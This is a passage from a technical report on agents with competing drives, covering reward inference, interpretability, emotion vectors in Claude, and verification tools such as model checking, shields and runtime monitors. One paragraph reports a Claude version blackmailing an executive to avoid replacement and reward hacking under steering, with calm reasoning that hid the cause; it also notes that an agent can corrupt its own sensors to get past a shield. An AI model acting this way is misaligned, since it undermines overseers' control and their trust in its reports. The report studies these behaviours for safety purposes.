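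In the task that combined all three instructions, the model's predicted direction was off by 27.7 degrees on average, compared with 51.1 degrees for a standard method without modules. A modular model with its discount factor fixed at 0.99 was off by 31.6 degrees, so most of the improvement probably came from the modules. The inferred rewards also carried over between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards from the obstacle task and the target task, the result nearly matched the rewards they inferred when people did both.

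Good predictions do not prove that the inferred weights are the real ones. The researchers also tried a version that fixed the reward at 1 or −1 for each module named in the instructions, set the other rewards to 0, and fitted only the discount factors. Its average error was close to the full model's in the path task (17.7 degrees versus 17.9) and the obstacle task (27.7 versus 27.4), but it did clearly worse whenever people had to collect targets.

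Different weights can fit the same actions for several reasons, which the inspection robot illustrates:

- **A wide range of weights gives the same choice.** If the robot multiplies its confusion values by a weight w, repeating the measurement scores 6 + 7w and recharging scores 7 + w. The robot repeats the measurement for any w above about 0.17, so watching this one decision cannot distinguish a weight of 0.2 from a weight of 20.
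- **Strong preferences look like consistent choices.** In Zhang's model, the reward appears only as a product with a number for how reliably the person picks the best action. Doubling every reward and halving the reliability leaves every prediction unchanged, so the method can recover only the relative sizes of the rewards.
- **Reward and patience can substitute for each other.** A dock two steps away is worth 8.1 if its reward is 10 and γ is 0.9, and also if its reward is 32.4 and γ is 0.5. At four steps the values are 6.6 and 2.0, so the observer has to see the robot choose at several distances.
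- **Some signals always agree.** If curiosity and boredom favour the new aisle on every occasion, behaviour reveals only their combined influence.

An assessor can narrow down which signal caused an action by testing the robot at different distances and charge levels, in situations where the signals would lead to different actions. If the robot's code is open to inspection, reading the weights is easier and more reliable.

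### Competing goals in a trained network

A network may also learn competing goals that its designers did not give it, and then there is no list of signals to read. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

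The team first looked for a pattern in the network's behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, three distances predicted its choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path.

The researchers then examined the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes in its intermediate layers. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. They identified 11 channels by eye that were most active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different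 place in that other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The same-place replacements served as a control, because any replacement might disturb the network. The 11 per cent also shows that these channels carry some information besides the cheese's location.

Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could send the network towards a chosen part of the maze, as though cheese were there. This did not always work, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. They also did not isolate the circuits that make the network head for the corner. They therefore identified one cause of the network's choices but not all of them, whereas a reward decomposition accounts for the whole difference between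 two actions by construction.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Researchers have found internal representations in language models that resemble the named signals of designed agents. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each set of stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in neutral text. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a pattern of activation associated with "desperate", for example. They could then measure how strongly that pattern appeared in the model's activations on any other text.

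To test whether these vectors were linked to preferences, the researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

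A correlation could arise without the vectors affecting anything, so the team used *steering*, adding vectors to the model's activations while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously level with another would win about 77 per cent of comparisons after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across the 35 vectors, those most strongly correlated with preference also had the largest effects, so the results were not just a general disturbance from editing the network. However, the edit applied to the words describing an activity, so it may have made the activity seem pleasant or hostile to the model without altering anything like the model's own mood.

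A battery level also persists until something changes it, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the model keeps an emotional state in persistent activity. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story. The "terrified" vector rose when a user cheerfully reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The model can still keep track of emotions indirectly by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation. In this report's terms, the vectors are closer to appraisals that the model repeats at every word than to needs that build up until something satisfies them. An assessor who finds high "desperate" activation therefore has to check whose desperation it represents.

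Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, the model read fictional emails about a plan to replace it and the extramarital affair of an executive involved in the plan. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector increased that rate, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The two vectors had the same effects on reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task.

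The model's wording was a poor guide to these influences. According to the technology news site The Decoder, reducing "calm" led to cheating accompanied by outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, someone who judged the model's state from its text would have missed the cause. A system like Springdrift, which computes its affect readings from activity logs, could miss it too.

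Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any feeling. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even the functional claim has only partial support. It points out that human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, whereas the study found a consistent pattern for each concept. It also argues that emotion in animals reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors only adjust its output. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because averaging over 1,200 stories will produce one pattern for each word however much the individual cases vary. The second is stronger, because arousal in Dörner's theory alters perception, planning and persistence together, which is much broader than a change in preferences or in the rate of cheating.

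McDermott's renaming test also helps here. If the researchers had called the "desperate" vector "vector 47", they would still have found that adding it makes blackmail and cheating more common. But the new name would give no reason to expect the vector to build up over a long task or fade after a success, as desperation does in people. The researchers would have to test for those patterns separately.

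## Testing and proving limits on behaviour

Explaining one action does not establish what the robot will do next week. For that, a designer has to set limits that every run must respect. "Look after the battery" is too vague to check, so the wishes have to become properties that a run either meets or breaks. For the invented inspection robot, they might be:

| Wish | Checkable property |
|---|---|
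| Never do anything forbidden | The robot never enters an aisle without enough charge to return to the dock |
| Serve every need | Whenever charge falls below 25 per cent, the robot is on the dock within ten minutes |
| Don't dither | Control passes between signals at most five times in any ten minutes |
| Let no signal override safety | The first property holds even when every other signal is at its maximum |

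Without the ten-minute deadline, no test could show that the robot had neglected its battery, because it might still recharge later. A robot that never leaves its dock meets all four properties, so the list also needs a property that requires a minimum number of scans.

A large enough signal, such as curiosity, can outweigh a safety penalty, so the program should remove unsafe actions before scoring the rest, as the floor on energy values does. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) does this for simulated agents with needs and emotions. Its program validates each action before considering it, then picks the one with the highest combined score. This blocks only the actions that the validation rules recognise as harmful.

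### One situation, many internal states

An agent's state includes its internal signals, as in Tiwari's formal definition, so the agent can respond differently to the same surroundings. An inspection robot that waits at 90 per cent charge for a worker to clear an aisle might try to squeeze past at 10 per cent, and testing it only at full charge would miss this.

Suppose an assessor divides each of the robot's four signals into low, medium and high. That makes 3⁴, or 81, internal states for every outside situation. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.1 per cent, the assessor needs enough clean runs to make that chance 5 per cent at most:

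n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Jose (2023) gives the general formula for the number of tests that must be passed without a failure, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R the required reliability. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation with no recorded complications is safe.

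Testing all 81 states at about 3,000 runs each takes about 243,000 runs, and the 95 per cent confidence applies to each state separately. To be 95 per cent confident in all 81 limits at once, the assessor would need about 7,400 runs without a failure per state, or about 600,000 in total. A single failure in one state's 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit for that state to about 0.16 per cent.

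Spreading 3,000 runs evenly over all 81 states requires much less testing, but it measures only the average failure rate. A state in which the robot fails 5 per cent of the time would add only 0.06 percentage points to that average, and with about 37 runs per state, it would have a 15 per cent chance of producing no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Repeating a deterministic simulation 3,000 times from the same starting point counts as one test. If the assessor uses 30 warehouse layouts 100 times each, and the layout alone determines whether the robot fails, there are only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 9.5 per cent. The limit applies only to the trained robot that was tested, in situations drawn from the same mix as the test situations.

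Targeted search looks for failures where they are most likely, such as states in which two actions have nearly equal scores. It can also vary one signal in small steps, as Prasad did with the strength of each fault, to find a threshold that three coarse levels would miss. One failure is enough to disprove a claim that the agent never does something, so a good search may make most of the runs unnecessary. But if the search finds no failures, its runs can't be used to estimate the failure rate in normal use, because they were not a random sample of it.

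Testers can reduce the number of runs more safely if they know how the program works. Suppose a fixed rule sends the robot to its dock whenever energy is low, and they can confirm from the code that no other signal can affect that rule. One set of tests then covers all 27 low-energy states, which reduces the total from 243,000 runs to 165,000.

### Checking every choice an agent program can make

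In *model checking*, a program follows every possible sequence of states in a system, rather than a sample of them, and reports any that breaks a stated property. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to agents whose programs explicitly list their beliefs, goals and plans. The checker runs the agent's actual code with every combination of inputs that the sensors could report.

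The researchers proved that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be bad, after they gave up trying to prove that nothing bad ever happens in the world. This change makes the problem finite, because the checker does not have to model the physical surroundings in detail.

In one case, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. At each point, the checker considered both possible reports, "human here" and "no human here". It proved that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty, and that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

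Dennis and colleagues could conclude that the robot will actually find the person only by also assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. A second robot lifts rubble until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. The checker could prove that this robot would form the intention to free the person, but not that it would succeed.

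The same method could check that the inspection robot never chooses a new aisle when it believes its charge is low. The checker could cover all 81 combinations of signal levels, and the sequences in which they occur, without 243,000 runs. The proof would not show that "low" begins at the right percentage or that the battery gauge works.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used this approach on a real four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a small separate agent monitors the distance sensor and stops the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They model-checked the agent's decisions, used a second verification tool on the code connecting it to the robot, and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

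The proof does not cover the sensor processing or the software that carries messages between components. The robot also needs enough distance to stop. At half a metre per second, it travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay could make it hit an obstacle after correctly deciding to stop.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the checker runs before deployment and so does not slow the agent down. It also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so an operator can confirm they match what the robot is supposed to do.

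### Checking probabilities and trade-offs

A robot's actions often have uncertain results, and its needs may conflict. Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance that a property holds, given a model that assigns a probability to each result. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) extended this technique to several objectives at once. The extended method computes the *Pareto curve*, the set of best available trade-offs, where improving the chance of meeting one objective reduces the chance of meeting another.

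They found that the best strategy may need memory and random choice. For example, suppose the inspection robot has two patrol plans:

| Plan | Chance of finishing all scans | Chance of keeping a battery reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Long patrol | 95% | 90% |
| Short patrol | 70% | 99% |
| Long patrol 42% of the time, short patrol otherwise | 80.5% | 95.2% |

If the operator requires at least 80 per cent for scans and 95 per cent for the reserve, neither plan meets both requirements alone, but the random mixture does on average. On days when the robot takes the long patrol, it still has a 10 per cent chance of using up its reserve, so the mixture would not suit an operator who needs 95 per cent for the reserve on every patrol.

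These methods can also answer conditional questions about one component. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) gives the example of finding the highest probability of a system-wide error if one component fails with a probability of at most 0.02. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates agent programs into input for a probabilistic checker. It also proposes that an agent use the checker while running to examine the consequences of its options before choosing.

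All these answers depend on the probabilities in the model. Suppose the inspection robot fails to dock 2 per cent of the time. If the model treats attempts as independent, two failures in a row have a probability of 0.04 per cent. But if a broken contact on the dock causes the failures, the second attempt will fail whenever the first does, and the probability is 2 per cent, or 50 times as high.

### Proving limits on switching

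A machine can become unstable if it switches too quickly between controllers that are each stable on their own. The time a controller stays active is its *dwell time*. *Uniting Control for Finite Time Stabilization of Nonlinear Detectable Systems* (2013) imposes a minimum dwell time, which limits the number of switches in any finite period.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, calculate how long the average dwell time must be when the controllers also adapt their settings during use:

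average dwell time > ln(jump) / (decay − sensitivity × adaptation rate)

"Decay" is the rate at which each controller reduces a measure of the system's error. "Jump" is the largest factor by which a switch can increase that measure, and "sensitivity" is how strongly adaptation affects it. In the simulated example, decay is 0.609 and jump is 2.2, so without adaptation the dwell time, or time between switches, must exceed 1.30 seconds. Faster adaptation raises this minimum. With a sensitivity of 0.8, it is 1.61 seconds at an adaptation rate of 0.15 and 3.77 seconds at a rate of 0.5. At rates above about 0.76, the formula gives no guarantee however slowly the system switches.

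Delays in sensing and computing reduce the same safety margin. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and a dwell time of 4 seconds, Eslami and Yu calculated a remaining margin of 0.217, and the simulated system settled. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a dwell time of 0.4 seconds, the margin was −4.662 and the system diverged. They call the sign of the margin a reliable early indicator of instability, but these two cases differ too much to test that claim. The theorem guarantees stability when the margin is positive, but a negative margin does not prove instability.

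The simulations support the theory only roughly. Eslami and Yu give two values for the observed boundary between stable and unstable switching, about 1.2 seconds in one part of the paper and 1.35 in another. The second value would mean that some dwell times above the guaranteed minimum were unstable. They estimated the constants in the formula, which may explain the mismatch.

They also prove that a switching margin can enforce a minimum dwell time:

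shortest time between switches = 2 × margin / fastest possible change in the score

Suppose the inspection robot keeps a score that compares recharging with exploring. It switches to recharging when the score reaches +3 and back to exploring when the score reaches −3. If the score can change by at most 0.05 per second, at least 120 seconds must pass between switches. But the proof requires a score that changes smoothly, and one odd reading can make the robot's confusion signal jump. To use the guarantee for confusion, the designer would have to smooth that signal, which would delay the robot's response.

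A timer that imposes a minimum wait between switches limits switching even when a signal jumps. However, *Robust output stabilization* (2009) notes that the system can drift during the wait. The override for urgent needs should therefore ignore the timer as well as the switching margin.

The dwell-time theorem applies better to the robot's motor controllers than to its needs. It assumes that every controller, if left active, reduces the whole error. Eating does not reduce thirst, so the animal that walked between food and water does not meet this condition.

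Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, studied a case closer to competing needs. Their simulated robot has two places to visit, and each visit becomes more urgent the farther the robot is from that place. The robot moves in a weighted mixture of the two directions. It calculates the weights from the urgencies, using an equation that other researchers developed to describe how honeybee swarms choose a nest.

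If urgency has too little effect on the weights, the robot stops halfway between the two places, which is called deadlock. If the effect is strong enough, the robot moves back and forth between them. For one setting of the equation, with urgency that responds instantly to distance, Reverdy and Koditschek proved that stable back-and-forth motion begins when the factor that multiplies urgency exceeds about 10.9. For urgency that responds with a short lag, their proof relies on a conjecture that they checked only numerically.

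A robot can move back and forth without serving both needs. Just above the threshold, the movement is small, so the robot would swing around the midpoint without reaching either place. A designer would need a factor well above the threshold and a separate check that the robot arrives. The proof assumes two equally important tasks, no obstacles and a robot that moves exactly as commanded. *Multi-Agent Recurrent Rendezvous Using Drive-Based Motivation* (2021) extends the model to several robots, but each still has only two tasks.

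### Blocking unsafe actions

Proving that a large learned policy never chooses a dangerous action is often impractical. A *shield* is a small program that checks each proposed action and blocks it if it would break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build shields automatically from formal rules. The shield works the same way regardless of what happens inside the learner, and in most of the paper's experiments it also improved learning. It mainly needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

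Suppose the inspection robot has 14 per cent charge and its curiosity module proposes a new aisle. Entering the aisle uses 4 per cent, returning to the dock from there uses 8, and the designer wants 3 left over. The trip needs 15 per cent, so the shield blocks it however large the curiosity value is, and the robot takes its next-best permitted action.

The guarantee holds only if those numbers are accurate. If the battery wears out and the return trip starts to use 12 per cent, the same shield would still let the robot leave with 15 per cent, and the robot would run out of charge in the aisle. The shield also has to act while a safe option remains, because blocking a new aisle does not help a robot that already has too little charge to get back.

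A shield can stop an agent from ever taking a forbidden action, but it can't ensure that the agent eventually takes a required one. A robot might propose entering the same forbidden aisle at every step and never go to the dock. The designer can have the shield count blocked proposals and send the robot to the dock after, say, five in a row. The counts also help diagnose faults that the shield doesn't fix. For example, a shield could have kept Prasad's "manic" agents out of the lava, but it wouldn't have corrected the faulty penalty that sent them there.

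*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends the related idea of a runtime monitor, which watches an agent and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. Engineers then need to verify only the small monitor, not every policy the agent might produce. The stopping agent in Safe-ROS is one such monitor.

Tools for building shields have become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects Tempest, a shield-building program, to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training agents. It describes Tempest as the only available tool of its kind for environments with random outcomes, as far as its creators know. The designer must still supply a model of the environment. Drives pose no special difficulty for a shield, but Shkolnikov did not test the outer boundary proposed for the artificial id.

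### When the agent keeps learning

Learning weakens these guarantees because it can change the policy after the engineer has tested it or proved limits on it. A limit based on 3,000 clean runs applies to one fixed policy. If the inspection robot updates its policy every night, the assessor would have to repeat all 243,000 runs each day or show that the update could not affect the result.

A proof about a robot's behaviour may not hold in practice if it depends on a learned signal, such as the robot's measure of its own confusion. A model checker can cover both high and low confusion without modelling how the robot computes it. If the checker shows that the robot never enters an aisle on low charge in either case, that result holds even when the confusion signal is wrong. But a proof that the robot always reports a faulty sensor depends on the signal being right.

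Changing weights can reverse a verified choice. If the curiosity module's action values from "Rules for choosing one action" are multiplied by a weight w, repeating the measurement totals 9 + 4w and entering the new aisle totals 8w. The robot stays out of the aisle as long as w is below 2.25, a limit that a check at w = 1 would not reveal. If the designer checks every weight up to 2 and prevents learning from raising w any higher, the robot will stay out of the aisle throughout training as long as the action values stay the same. The modules may also revise those values, so they need limits too.

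Dennis and colleagues treat correct sensors as a fact about the surroundings, but an agent that can influence its own measurements may make that assumption false if it benefits from a false reading. A shield that reads the same corrupted battery gauge as the agent will consistently approve unsafe trips, so it should read the second gauge described in "How these agents go wrong".

The dwell-time formula has similar problems. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that its constants may be hard to establish for complex decision-makers such as large language models. The strongest practical guarantees therefore come from a small fixed program that has its own sensors and limits what the learned part can do. Tests are still needed to show whether the learned part does its job within those limits.

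### Recent work on agents with internal motivation

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to formally verify an agent whose own drives compete for control. The closest work addresses switching in general, robots without drives, or emotion in a different role, such as human emotion in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (2026).

Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, present a program that checks a recorded sequence of states and actions against rules. It can represent a need or a goal as high, low or undecided. The rules specify which conditions trigger or inhibit an action and which actions cannot happen together. The program could check the inspection robot's logs for times when the robot entered an aisle on low charge, but it would not cover sequences missing from the logs.

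Mendez and Brännström's test for whether rules are consistent can also miss conflicts between competing drives, because it compares rules only in pairs. Suppose low charge triggers docking, high confusion triggers a repeat measurement, and the robot cannot do both at once. Any two of these rules can hold together, so the set passes. But when charge is low and confusion is high, no action satisfies all three rules, and the program would report a violation whatever the robot did. Adding a rule that low charge inhibits repeat measurements resolves the conflict by requiring the robot to dock. The designer has to choose between the two drives in this way before the program can check whether the robot follows that choice.
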